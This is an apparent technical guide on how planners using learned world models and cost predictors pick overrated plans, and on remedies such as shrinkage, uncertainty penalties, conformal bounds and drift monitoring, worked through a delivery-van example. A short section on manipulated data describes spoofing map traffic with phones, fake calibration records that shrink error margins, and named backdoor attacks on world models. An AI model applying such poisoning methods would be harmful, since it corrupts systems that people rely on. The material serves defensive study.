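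Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, gave the opposite result. The known solution did not have a lower cost than the planner's candidates in any of the 67 failures. When Jia and colleagues applied the cost formula to the images that the robot actually reached, a successful plan had a lower cost than a failed one with probability 0.94. On predicted images this probability was 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so the problem was the predictions rather than the formula. When both plans were for the same task, the predicted cost ranked only 25% of such pairs correctly, which is worse than chance, because the planner chose the plans that the model overrated most.

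Searching more helps with one kind of failure but not reliably with the other. On PushT, a search four times larger raised the number of tasks solved from 62 to 70 of 96 with one model and from 68 to 70 with another. On Metaworld, the larger search found a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43 with the first model. With the second they rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance. Changes in predicted cost correlated with changes in real cost on PushT (rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.24) but not on Metaworld (−0.10 and −0.02). This difference between the two environments was statistically clear only for the first model.

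The kind of failure depends on the model's accuracy as well as the task. Jia and colleagues kept PushT unchanged but stored the model's numbers with less precision. For the first model, the share of scoring failures rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. This fits the bound. When errors are small compared with the differences between plans, the planner fails only if it never tried a good plan. When errors are large, it mostly picks the plan that the model overrates most.

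Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, attribute at least 55% of reported failures on three similar benchmarks to the search. When they drew one movement for every five time steps instead of five independent ones, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts. The 55% is not comparable with the counts above because they attribute to the search every failure that another planner could avoid with the same model, which can include failures caused by plans that the model overrates.

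### When longer searches lose good plans

A planner can also find a good plan and then replace it with a worse one. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, carried out the current plan after every round of the search. On the Wall task, where an agent has to go through a door to another room, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

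These losses are partly due to errors that do not average to zero. In the training data for Wall, the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images, but the stored positions changed by only one. The model therefore underestimated how far the agent would move, and the search exploited this error by choosing movements that were too large. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the final plan lost 5% of the solved problems instead of 52%. The faulty model had passed the usual test on held-out data.

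The model's predictions also can't be used to identify bad plans reliably. Tian and colleagues tried the predicted cost and several measures of how unusual the predicted states were, but the best of these separated good plans from bad ones with a probability of only 0.63. The search had already selected plans whose predicted outcomes looked normal.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, found that one model's ranking of recorded movements had a correlation of 0.41 with their real outcomes, but the correlation was −0.03 for plans that came out of a long search. As the planner improved its plans in small steps, the real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and was 23.4 after 90. The gap between real and predicted error nearly doubled from start to finish. A model's accuracy on ordinary plans is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the plans that a search will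 pick.

### The known-solution test for a symbolic planner

No published study appears to have made these measurements on a symbolic planner with learned costs or effects. Morales and colleagues noted in 2024 that very little work had learned action costs for planning. The closest study, *Decision-Focused Learning to Predict Action Costs for Planning*, reports the regret of the chosen plans, but not how far their predicted costs fall below the true ones or how this gap changes as the search continues.

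The size of the effect may well differ between the two planners. The visual planner can exploit errors anywhere in a continuous range of movements, whereas the van planner, with its hand-written rules, can only exploit errors in the costs of a fixed list of drives. But the van planner's A* search finds the plan with the lowest predicted cost, while the visual planner's CEM often doesn't.

The known-solution test is easy to run on a symbolic planner:

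1. Collect tasks for which a good plan is known, from recorded trips or from a planner that uses the true model of a simulator.
2. Run the planner with the learned model, and keep the tasks where its plan fails or costs much more than the known one.
3. Put the known plan through the learned model action by action. Check the preconditions, apply the predicted effects and add up the predicted costs.
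4. Compare the total with the predicted cost of the plan that the planner returned.

If the learned model forbids one of the plan's actions or predicts that the plan misses the goal, the model is too strict, and search cannot find the plan. If the model allows the plan and predicts a lower cost for it than for the returned plan, the search failed. If the predicted cost is the same or higher, the scoring failed, and the builder can find the responsible actions by comparing predicted and true costs along both plans.

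For the van, the known highway plan has a predicted time of 45 minutes. The planner returned the ford route, which was predicted to take 37 minutes but actually takes 50. This is a scoring failure. If the planner had stopped searching early and returned a detour with a predicted time of 60 minutes, that would be a search failure. A* cannot produce a search failure if its heuristic never overestimates the predicted remaining cost, so a search failure in A* points to a faulty heuristic or a bug.

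The result depends on which known plan the builder uses, so the test is worth repeating with a second known plan. Jia and colleagues did this for 50 Metaworld failures, and the label changed in only one.

Tian and colleagues' test also works for planners that return a first plan quickly and then look for lower-cost ones. The builder runs every plan in a simulator and counts the tasks where a later plan fails or costs more than an earlier one. If this happens often, extra search time is making the plans worse.

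### Shrinking the estimates

If the scoring is at fault, one remedy is to move each prediction towards what is normal for similar actions. Suppose the true times of comparable roads have mean m and standard deviation τ, and the prediction errors have standard deviation σ. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate after seeing a prediction c is

m + k(c − m), with k = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

For the ten back roads, let m be 110 minutes, τ 10 and σ 20, so k is 0.2. A back road predicted to take 85 minutes is now estimated at 105, so the van stays on the 100-minute highway. The planner now chooses a back road only if its predicted time is below 60 minutes, which lowers the chance that it picks one of the ten from 97.5% to 6%.

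Smith and Winkler propose this kind of correction, and it removes the curse if m, τ and σ are right. The lecture notes *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) object that someone has to supply these distributions. A builder can estimate them from past trips, but trips on little-used roads are scarce. The correction also makes the planner miss some routes that really are faster. A back road that takes 80 minutes will typically have a prediction near 80 and a corrected estimate of 104, so the van stays on the highway and loses 20 minutes.

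Shrinking doesn't always change the decision. If all plans have the same m and k, it leaves their order unchanged and only makes the predicted time more realistic. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with choosing among tested treatments, shows that improving the choice and accurately estimating the winner's value call for different corrections.

Shrinking every drive's estimated time towards one overall average brings back the bias towards plans with few steps. A route with two 20-minute drives takes 40 minutes, and one with six 6-minute drives takes 36. If each estimate is moved halfway towards an average of 10 minutes, the drives become 15 and 8 minutes long, so the totals become 30 and 48 and the planner switches to the slower route. It is better to shrink each estimate towards the time expected for that particular road, based for example on its length and speed limit.

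*Learning Shortest Paths When Data is Scarce* (Matsypura, Pan and Wang, 2026) starts from a traffic simulator and estimates a correction for each road. The method balances matching the few real measurements against keeping corrections similar for similar roads. If the simulator predicts a travel time 3 minutes too short on one measured road, the method also raises the estimates for similar unmeasured roads. This helps only if the simulator's errors are similar on those roads.

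Correcting noisy costs with a wrong assumption about how they are related can do more harm than the noise itself. Aldridge-Krawciw and Aldridge (2026), in *Low-Rank Denoising for Predict-then-Optimize*, simulated a small grid of 40 roads and measured each cost once, with an error of up to 50%. When five hidden factors determined all costs linearly, planning with the raw measurements gave a regret of 6.7%, and keeping only the five strongest common patterns in the data lowered it to 1.5%. When the relationship was strongly nonlinear, the same method raised regret from 4.6% to 12.4%. The Ledoit-Wolf method, which sets the strength of shrinkage from the data, reduced regret in both cases, to 1.8% and 2.9%. The networks were small and synthetic, but these results are a good reason to test how a correction affects regret before using it.

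### Penalising uncertain predictions

A planner can instead add a penalty to each predicted cost, such as κ times the standard deviation of the prediction's error. With κ = 1, a back road predicted to take 85 minutes, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, counts as 105. A highway predicted to take 100 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, counts as 102, so the planner chooses the highway.

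In a planner that adds up costs action by action, the penalty makes plans with many actions look worse than they are. Four drives with independent errors of 5 minutes each have a combined standard deviation of 10 minutes, but adding up the four separate penalties gives 20. The variances of independent errors add up, so a penalty on the variance avoids this problem and still works with A*. If the errors are related, for example because rain slows every road, the sum of the variances is too small.

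When the model does not output an uncertainty estimate, a common substitute is to train several models and penalise plans for which their predictions disagree. Tian and colleagues used this method with five models on Wall and raised the share of successful plans from 39% to 61%. Each plan then needs five predictions instead of one, and the method misses errors that all the models have learned from the same faulty data.

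Penalties also make the planner less likely to try anything new. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this dilemma for self-driving cars. Within the range of its training data, a planner can hardly do better than the drivers who produced the data, and outside that range it tends to choose manoeuvres that the model overrates. *SAFER* therefore widens the data. Weaker drivers make mistakes in a simulator, an expert labels what they should have done, and the model later learns from the planner's own driving. The simulator must be realistic enough for its accidents to be informative.

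### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues propose checking a plan against its own predicted states. They train a small second network to infer the action between two successive states. The planner applies this network to the predicted states of each candidate plan and adds a penalty for every inferred action that doesn't match the planned one. If a plan contains movements that its predicted states don't reflect, the prediction is wrong. The check added 0.2% to 3.1% to the planning time.

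In these experiments the world model predicted one state for every five actions. Many different sets of five actions lead to the same state, so the network can only recover their sum. Recovering the sum raised success on Wall to 76%, compared with 64% for a version meant to recover each action separately.

The table shows the share of final plans that succeeded on three tasks. Wall and TwoRoom are navigation tasks, and in Cube a robot arm moves a cube.

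| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard search, 30 rounds | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| Three times as many candidates | 45% | 59% | 76% |
| Twice as many rounds | 28% | 64% | 75% |
| Stopping early | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| Only movements within the range of the training data | 52% | 61% | 70% |
| Penalty for disagreement among models | 61% | not tested | not tested |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 79% | 81% |
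| Model retrained on corrected data | 82% | not tested | not tested |

The check can reduce success where the planner already works. On PushT with one of the models, it lowered success from 67% to 52%, and on a maze task from 100% to 92%. Tian and colleagues recommend it only for planners that often fail on problems they had already solved.

A symbolic planner with a learned effect predictor could use the same idea. Suppose the planner chooses the action "drive to the riverbank" and the predictor returns a state with the van on the far bank. A second model would infer that the van had crossed the ford, and the planner would penalize the plan because the inferred action differs from the chosen one. This check doesn't help when only the costs are learned, because the predicted states then come from hand-written rules.

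### Limiting the search and staying near known plans

Stopping the search early is the easiest remedy, but the right moment differs between tasks, so the builder has to choose it using separate problems. It did not help on TwoRoom, as the table shows. When the search itself causes failures, stopping early causes more of them. It also makes little sense for A*, which returns no plan until it finishes.

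A builder can instead limit which plans the search considers. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues took the 30 recorded demonstrations whose start and end best matched it. Using the model to choose among the 30 solved at most 87 tasks, while averaging their movements without the model solved 127. On Wall, however, averaging solved only 3 of 64 tasks, because the demonstrations passed through the door at different times. A search that started from the demonstrations solved 59.

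Symbolic plans can't be averaged, since there is no route halfway between the highway and the ford. The closest equivalent is to collect routes that drivers have used for similar deliveries and use the cost estimator to choose among them. Liu and colleagues did this with robots. They generated 100 plans with a network trained on recorded movements, then used the world model to choose one. The real error was 20.2, lower than at any point in the long search. A van planner could also keep its normal search but restrict it to roads with, say, at least 20 recorded trips.

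Any of these limits keeps the planner from using routes that nobody has tried, so its predictions for those routes stay uncorrected unless the dispatcher deliberately sends a few vans along them and accepts some late deliveries.

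## Getting error bounds for a single prediction

Weiss and Kaminka's planning method assumes that every true cost lies between a lower and an upper bound, but most learned models return only a number or a next state, so the builder has to add the bounds. Good bounds are narrow and have high coverage, which is the share of cases in which they contain the true value. Bounds of 0 and 1,000 minutes cover almost every drive but don't help a planner choose between two roads.

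### Physical limits

If a road is 20 km long and no van averages over 100 km/h, the drive takes at least 12 minutes, whatever the model predicts. This bound needs no training data. The same calculation gives a valid bound for every road, so the search can't find a road where the bound is false unless the recorded length is wrong. Similar limits apply to predicted next states. A van can't gain fuel by driving or arrive at a place that no road connects to its starting point.

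Physical limits rarely give a useful upper bound, because a closed road can delay a van for hours. The lower bounds they give are loose, so tighter bounds have to come from data. For example, a van in city traffic may average 25 km/h and take four times as long as the lower bound.

### Disagreement among models

The spread of several models' predictions, which a planner can use as a penalty, can also help set bounds. If five models predict between 21 and 24 minutes for one road and between 15 and 40 for another, the data provide little information about the second road. The spread is not yet a bound, because how often the actual time will fall within it is unknown. It also leaves out ordinary variation between trips, such as delays at red lights, which the models couldn't predict however much data they had.

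Models' predictions can also agree where none of the models has any data. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) tested robot planners that predict the outcome of each action as a video. It scaled regret so that the best action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. When 5% of the training clips showed something other than the robot's default action, choosing actions by a lower bound from ten models gave a regret of 0.24, compared with 0.26 for a single model without a bound. With 25% of such clips, both methods gave 0.13. In one task where such clips were very rare, adding 300 clips of the actions with the highest model uncertainty gave a regret of 0.38, while adding 300 clips of actions missing from the data gave 0.29. A builder should therefore count the recorded trips on each road as well as measure disagreement.

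### Quantile prediction

A model can also learn to predict a bound directly. Instead of the average travel time, it predicts the time that 90% of trips stay below, which is the 90th percentile. The training program only needs a different loss. For a predicted value q and a true time y, the loss is

0.9 × (y − q) if y is above q, and 0.1 × (q − y) if it is below.

A prediction that is 10 minutes too low adds 9 to the loss, and one that is 10 minutes too high adds 1. The average loss is lowest when 10% of the true times lie above the prediction q. A second model, trained with the loss weights swapped, predicts the 10th percentile, and the two predictions bound an interval with a nominal coverage of 80%.

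These intervals are wider on roads where travel times vary more. But the percentiles are also predictions, so if the model overfits its training trips or has the wrong form, fewer than 90% of new trips may fall below the predicted 90th percentile.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build bounds with a guaranteed average coverage. It works with any model and assumes nothing about the shape of the errors. For travel times, the procedure is as follows:

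1. Choose α, the share of drives that may fall outside the bounds, here 10%.
2. Set aside N recorded drives that the model did not see in training. These form the calibration set.
3. For each drive, compute the difference between the true and the predicted time, ignoring the sign.
4. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take number k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This error is the margin.
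5. For each new prediction, subtract the margin to get the lower bound and add it to get the upper bound.

Suppose that 19 drives took this many minutes longer than predicted, with negative numbers for drives that were faster:

−6, −4, −3, −2, −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 16

Without their signs, and sorted, the errors are:

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 16

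Here k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th error is 9 minutes. The predicted time for the ford crossing is 22 minutes, so its bounds are 13 and 31 minutes.

If the new drive comes from the same source as the 19 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are ranked from smallest to largest. It exceeds the 18th-smallest calibration error only if it ranks 19th or 20th, which has a 2 in 20 chance, or 10%. The guarantee depends on the drives being exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 drives is equally probable. It holds even if the model is inaccurate, though a poor model gets a wide margin.

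Higher coverage takes more data. For 99% coverage, k would be 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the procedure gives no finite bound. A finite bound at that level takes at least 99 drives.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) points out that coverage varies between calibration sets. With 19 drives, there is an 8% chance that the margin covers fewer than 80% of future drives. A builder who wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage can take the largest of 29 errors as the margin, because the chance that all 29 fall within the lowest 90% of errors is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%.

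A fixed margin of 9 minutes is too wide for a short street and may be too narrow for a mountain road. One remedy is to divide each error by the spread of the models' predictions for that drive before sorting. If the 18th ratio is 3, a road with a spread of 2 minutes gets a margin of 6 minutes, and a road with a spread of 5 minutes gets 15. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) similarly uses a learned model of the uncertainty, which may be wrong, to set the shape of the bounds, and then sets their size with the conformal step.

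If an effect predictor returns numbers, such as a position, the error can be the distance between the predicted and the true next state, as in *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026). For yes-or-no facts, if the predictor gives a probability for each outcome, the error can be 1 minus the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. If the 18th error is 0.6, the procedure keeps every outcome with a predicted probability of at least 0.4. A predicted probability of 0.93 that the ford is passable leaves only that outcome. At 0.55 both outcomes remain, so a cautious planner would not rely on the ford.

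### Why average coverage fails for the actions a planner picks

The crossing actually takes 35 minutes, outside the bounds of 13 and 31. The guarantee allows such misses up to 10% of the time, but a planner encounters them more often because of the optimizer's curse.

Suppose again that all routes take 100 minutes and that the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. Adding 12.8 minutes to a prediction gives an upper bound that holds for 90% of routes. The planner chooses the route with the lowest prediction, so the bound fails for that route if it fails for any route. With ten routes, the bound holds for the chosen route with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

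| Routes compared | Chance that the ordinary 90% bound holds for the chosen route | Margin needed for a 90% chance that all bounds hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 12.8 minutes |
| 3 | 73% | 18.2 minutes |
| 10 | 35% | 23.1 minutes |
| 30 | 4% | 27.0 minutes |
| 100 | below 0.01% | 30.7 minutes |

Real routes differ in length and share roads, so the loss is usually smaller, but it can still be large. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug-discovery dataset in which conformal prediction had a nominal error rate of 1%, but more than 30% of the compounds it singled out as active were inactive.

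A planner may also need predictions for actions unlike any in the calibration set, such as driving down a back road that no van has used. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) describes this problem in molecular design, where a program uses the model's predictions to choose new molecules, so the new cases follow a different distribution from the old ones. In *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026), the possible loss of coverage grows with the distance to the nearest calibration data.

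### Calibrating on the actions a planner would choose

Jin and Ren restore the guarantee by calibrating only on comparable cases. Their method puts each calibration case in the place of the new one and keeps it only if the same selection rule would have picked it. If 40 of 200 recorded drives are kept, k is ⌈41 × 0.9⌉ = 37, and the margin is the 37th smallest of the 40 errors. Coverage among selected cases is then at least 90%.

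The method suits selection from a list of interchangeable candidates, but a planner selects drives that fit together into a route, so it is simpler to treat each delivery task as one case. The builder runs the planner on, say, 50 past tasks, has vans carry out the chosen plans, and records the largest error among the drives in each plan. The conformal margin from these 50 errors covers the error on every drive in the next plan with at least 90% probability.

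This works only as long as the planner stays the same. If it starts using the new bounds to choose routes, its routes will change, and the errors on them may be larger. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a car passing a pedestrian who moves away from it, with a predictor that ignored this reaction. In each round they ran the current plan 1,000 times, computed a new margin for the pedestrian's position and planned again. Coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds, because each new margin changed the car's path and therefore the pedestrian's behaviour.

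They fixed this by adding a correction to the margin in proportion to how much the plan had changed, which kept coverage at its 90% target. In a second simulation, with drones, the uncorrected margin did not lose coverage this way, because the other drones' behaviour barely depended on the plan. The correction assumes that a small change in the plan has a small effect on the errors. A van planner switches from the highway to the ford in one jump, so the correction could be too large to be useful. It is easier to pick routes by predicted time and use the bounds only to promise an arrival time.

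### Bounds that hold for all candidates at once

If the bounds hold for every candidate plan at once, they also hold for the chosen one, however the planner chooses. Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026), in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, calibrate such bounds for robots. For each calibration problem, they find the largest error on any plan that solves the problem according to the model, then compute the conformal margin from these largest errors. Running every plan on the real robot is impossible, so they use a limited number, which makes the guarantee approximate. A delivery firm has the same difficulty, because it can't measure the model's error on roads its vans did not take.

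The table's last column shows how much the bounds widen. With ten equal routes, the margin rises from 12.8 to 23.1 minutes. It grows slowly after that, but a planner that compares thousands of routes still needs about three times the ordinary margin.

*Joint upper-bound coverage and route-choice utility* (Long, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used recorded road speeds from Beijing and Chengdu to measure how much a joint bound improves coverage and how much it worsens route choice. The tests covered 14 days and 150 pairs of start and destination per city, with three candidate routes for each pair. The planner chose the route with the lowest upper bound. The ordinary bound was the 90th percentile of simulated travel times. The joint bound added a multiple of each route's spread, calibrated so that all three routes' bounds would hold at once 90% of the time. M1 and M2 are two forecasting models.

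| City and model | Chosen route within its ordinary bound | Chosen route within its joint bound | Average gap between median and bound, ordinary and joint | Change in share of late trips with joint bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, M1 | 87.7% | 94.2% | 2.0 and 3.3 minutes | +0.16 points |
| Chengdu, M1 | 79.5% | 90.3% | 4.0 and 9.0 minutes | +0.78 points |
| Chengdu, M2 | 81.1% | 93.0% | 3.0 and 6.9 minutes | +0.92 points |

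The joint bounds restored coverage, but choosing by them led to slightly worse routes. They add more time to routes with a large spread, so the planner sometimes rejects such a route for one that is usually slower. In Chengdu with M2, 18.4% of trips were late when the planner chose by joint bound, 17.5% when it chose by ordinary bound and 16.8% when it chose by average predicted time. Joint bounds hold for whichever of the three routes the planner picks, so it can choose by average predicted time and still quote the joint bound to the customer.

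### Distribution shift

Every data-based bound relies on new drives resembling the recorded ones. If roadworks added 6 minutes to each of the 19 calibration drives, while the model and the 9-minute margin stayed the same, five of the drives would fall outside their bounds instead of one.

The online grocery service Instacart went through a much larger shift. Its model predicts whether a shopper will find an item in a particular store, much as an effect predictor predicts whether a van will get across the ford. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% after customers began stockpiling goods in mid-March 2020 because of the pandemic. Instacart then trained the model on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks, and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By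 June, accuracy had recovered to about 85%.

Shifts are usually slower. Google predicts how long virtual machines will run so that its scheduler can place them on physical servers. According to *LAVA* (2024), accuracy held up for several months after deployment, but the model had to be retrained about once a month to keep it high, because new kinds of workloads appeared and existing ones began to behave differently.

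Using only recent errors keeps a bound current but limits how high its coverage can be. A firm with five comparable trips a day can compute a 90% margin from the last two days, since nine errors are enough. A 99% margin needs 99 errors, and the oldest of those would be almost three weeks old.

### Detecting drift

A monitor can track the model's inputs or its errors. Inputs are available immediately, but many of them change without making the predictions worse. *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network* (2026) found significant shifts in the weather data in nearly 85% of comparisons between periods, while the data on operations and the network stayed stable in over 93%. An alarm on the weather inputs would therefore go off most of the time.

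Errors are a better signal, but the monitor can count a miss only after the van has finished the drive, and it needs many drives to distinguish a shift from bad luck. Suppose it raises an alarm when at least ten of the last 50 trips are misses. With 90% coverage, the chance of a false alarm in any one such window is 2.5%. The roadworks raise the miss rate to about 26%, so once all 50 trips date from after the change, the chance of an alarm is nearly 90%. At five trips a day, it takes ten days to collect those 50 trips.

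*Orbit-AWARE* (2026) measured such a delay in a simulation of a satellite that can send only some of its observations to the ground. The model's scores drifted over 18 time windows, and between windows 10 and 11 unimportant observations began to score higher than critical ones. A rule-based drift alarm did not respond until window 17. The paper's own method responded in window 3 but still delivered only 40 of the 130 critical observations, compared with 35 for the rule-based alarm.

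Monitoring can also take more time than it saves. In *SWatcher+*, Liu, Capol and colleagues (2026) first monitored database query planners by tracking a random sample of predictions and retraining the model when their errors grew. This added 116 seconds of work and made the queries only 66 seconds faster. Their improved system tracks only predictions whose errors lead to bad plans, and corrects them immediately without waiting for retraining. With one of three models, it beat retraining at regular intervals on 14 of 16 types of query, even when the interval was the best possible one. A van planner could likewise monitor only the few roads where a wrong travel time would change the route, and replace outdated predictions with the latest measured times.

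### Manipulated data

Someone can also deliberately change a planner's data. In early 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin at walking pace. The phones reported their positions to Google, and Google Maps showed a nonexistent traffic jam on one of the main bridges over the Spree (The Guardian, *Berlin artist uses 99 phones to trick Google into traffic jam alert*, 2020). According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), each phone had its own SIM card, and others later repeated the trick, in one case with as few as 20 phones.

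A planner using this map's travel times would have sent vans around an open bridge. Conformal bounds don't protect against this, because the false reports are not exchangeable with the calibration drives. Ordinary misses are spread over many trips, but an attacker can choose the road and hour at which the bounds fail. Physical limits still prevent false data from making a road look faster than a van can drive, but false data can make any road look blocked.

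Manipulated records can also damage the bounds. Suppose someone adds 20 fake drives with an error of zero to the 19 real ones. The set now has 39 drives and k is 36, so the margin is the 16th smallest real error. It shrinks from 9 minutes to 6, and coverage of real drives falls from 90% to 80%. Attacks on training data work in a similar way. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists BadDreamer, which attacks a model's data and observations, and TrojanWorld, which targets the feedback used to update a model.

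Map data can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with them. Drivers' reports of accidents and obstacles on Google Maps normally expire if nobody confirms them, but in October 2026 some stayed active for hours or even days (McNeal, 2026, *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*). For most delivery firms, such faults are probably more common than sabotage. The planner can guard against both by comparing the map with the speeds of the firm's own vans, limiting how far a single source can move a prediction, and occasionally sending a van down a road that the map shows as blocked for unusually long.

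## Working out how reliable a whole plan is

Whether the van arrives, and when, depends on every action in the plan. To estimate either, the builder has to combine the bounds and probabilities for single actions. How to combine them depends largely on whether the errors share a cause.

### Adding up cost bounds

Suppose a delivery has three drives, which take 10 to 14, 20 to 30 and 5 to 6 minutes. If all three bounds hold, the whole trip takes 35 to 50 minutes. The upper bound divided by the lower bound is the plan's cost uncertainty ratio, here 50/35, or about 1.43. *Planning with Multiple Action-Cost Estimates* (Weiss and Kaminka, 2023) uses this ratio to limit how much more a chosen plan can cost than the best one, even though the best plan's cost is unknown.

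Write L(p) and U(p) for the lower and upper bounds on the cost of a plan p, c(p) for its true cost, η(p) for its cost uncertainty ratio and c\* for the true cost of the best plan. The planner chooses the plan p with the smallest lower bound. Then:

1. L(p) ≤ c\*, because L(p) is no higher than the best plan's lower bound, which is no higher than c\*.
2. c(p) ≤ U(p) = η(p) · L(p), by the definition of the ratio.
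3. Therefore c(p) ≤ η(p) · c\*.

If the 35-to-50-minute trip has the smallest lower bound of all plans, it takes at most 43% longer than the fastest one.

The ratio of a plan's upper bound to its lower bound limits how far the plan can be from optimal only if no other plan has a smaller lower bound. Suppose one route takes 50 to 52 minutes and another takes 30 to 60. The first route's ratio is only 1.04, but the second route might take 30 minutes, so the first could take 52/30 = 1.73 times as long as the second. Dividing a plan's upper bound by the smallest lower bound among all plans gives a limit that holds for any plan. The plan with the smallest upper bound therefore has the strongest guarantee, but finding it takes a second search.

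A plan's ratio is the average of its actions' ratios (1.4, 1.5 and 1.2 in the example), weighted by their lower bounds, so it does not grow with the length of the plan. If every drive has a ratio of at most 1.5, so does a plan with a hundred drives. Better estimates help most on long, uncertain drives. If a slower but more accurate estimator gives 22 to 26 minutes for the middle drive, the trip takes 37 to 46 minutes and its ratio falls to 1.24. Weiss and Kaminka's search algorithm, ACE, obtains such estimates only as needed to reach a target ratio.

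### When a lower bound is wrong

Weiss and Kaminka assume that every true cost lies within its bounds. Suppose the best plan takes 40 minutes, but a learned model puts its lower bound at 55. Another plan has correct bounds of 50 and 60 minutes. The planner chooses this second plan because its lower bound is the smallest, and certifies that it takes at most 60/50 = 1.2 times as long as the best plan. If the trip takes 60 minutes, the true ratio is 60/40 = 1.5. Someone checking the trip log would not see the mistake, because the van's trip time was within the chosen plan's bounds.

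The proof uses only the chosen plan's upper bound and the best plan's lower bound. Since nobody knows which plan is best, every plan needs a lower bound that holds. Physical limits can provide these. If road lengths and top speeds show that no route takes less than 30 minutes, the chosen plan, with its upper bound of 60 minutes, gets a weaker but true certificate of 60/30 = 2.

The upper bound usually has to be estimated from data, so the optimizer's curse makes the true cost exceed it more often for the chosen plan than for others. If a road closure could delay a van indefinitely, the only valid upper bound is infinite and the ratio gives no guarantee.

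### Independent and shared errors

Statistical bounds are expected to fail some of the time. If a plan has twenty drives and each drive's bounds hold with 95% probability, independently of the others, all twenty hold with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To make all twenty hold at least 95% of the time, the builder can allow each drive's bounds a failure rate of 5%/20, or 0.25%. This works even if the failures aren't independent, because the chance that at least one drive's bounds fail is never more than the sum of the individual chances. But a conformal margin at that level requires at least 399 recorded drives.

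The total time can stay within its bounds even when a single drive does not. On the ford route, the 9-minute margin calculated earlier gives bounds of 6 to 24 minutes for the drive to the riverbank and 13 to 31 for the crossing, which add up to 19 to 55. The crossing took 35 minutes, outside its bounds, but the drive to the riverbank took the predicted 15, so the total of 50 minutes was within its bounds.

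For an arrival time, then, the builder needs the likely error in the total. Suppose the predictions for twenty drives are right on average and each has an error with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. If the errors are independent, slow drives and fast drives partly offset each other, and the total has a standard deviation of 3 × √20, or 13 minutes. If one cause, such as rain, shifts every drive by the same amount, nothing offsets and the figure is 3 × 20 = 60 minutes. In general, for n drives whose errors have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ between every pair, it is

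σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation for 20 drives | For 80 drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 0.1 | 23 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 0.5 | 43 minutes | 171 minutes |
| 1 | 60 minutes | 240 minutes |

Even a small correlation of 0.1 between the errors for individual drives triples the error in the total trip time over eighty drives. If each drive takes about 10 minutes and the errors are independent, the total error falls from 7% of the trip time to 3% as the trip grows from twenty drives to eighty. With a correlation of 0.1, it falls only from 11% to 10%.

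Adding up the bounds for single drives amounts to assuming that all errors are shared. If errors are normally distributed and the 95% bound for each drive is about 5.9 minutes on either side of the prediction, the bounds for twenty drives add up to 118 minutes on either side. If the errors are independent, the 95% bound for the total is only 26 minutes on either side.

The builder can use the trip log to check which assumption is closer to the truth. If the errors in predicted total time for past twenty-drive trips have a standard deviation of 23 minutes, the average correlation between the errors of individual drives is about 0.1. The builder can also skip the formula and apply the conformal procedure to the error in each trip's total, which already includes the effect of any shared causes. The calibration trips should then come from many days, because twenty trips on one rainy afternoon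 provide little more information about the effect of rain than a single trip.

### Multiplying the reliability of steps

A fast drive can make up for a slow one, but a plan fails if any of its actions can't be carried out. Suppose a plan has thirty steps and the effect predictor has a 98% chance of being right about each. If its errors are independent, the chance that it is right about all thirty is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99.83% chance of being right about each step.

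If errors in different steps may be related, a plan of thirty steps that each work 98% of the time can have any probability of success from 40% to 98%. The probability is lowest if two errors never occur on the same trip, because the thirty error rates of 2% then add up to 60%. It is highest if all the errors occur together, for example on flood days. Suppose a van has to cross the ford on the way out and again on the way back, and the river is low enough on 80% of days. The van can make both crossings on nearly 80% of days, not the 64% that multiplying gives, because the river hardly changes between them.

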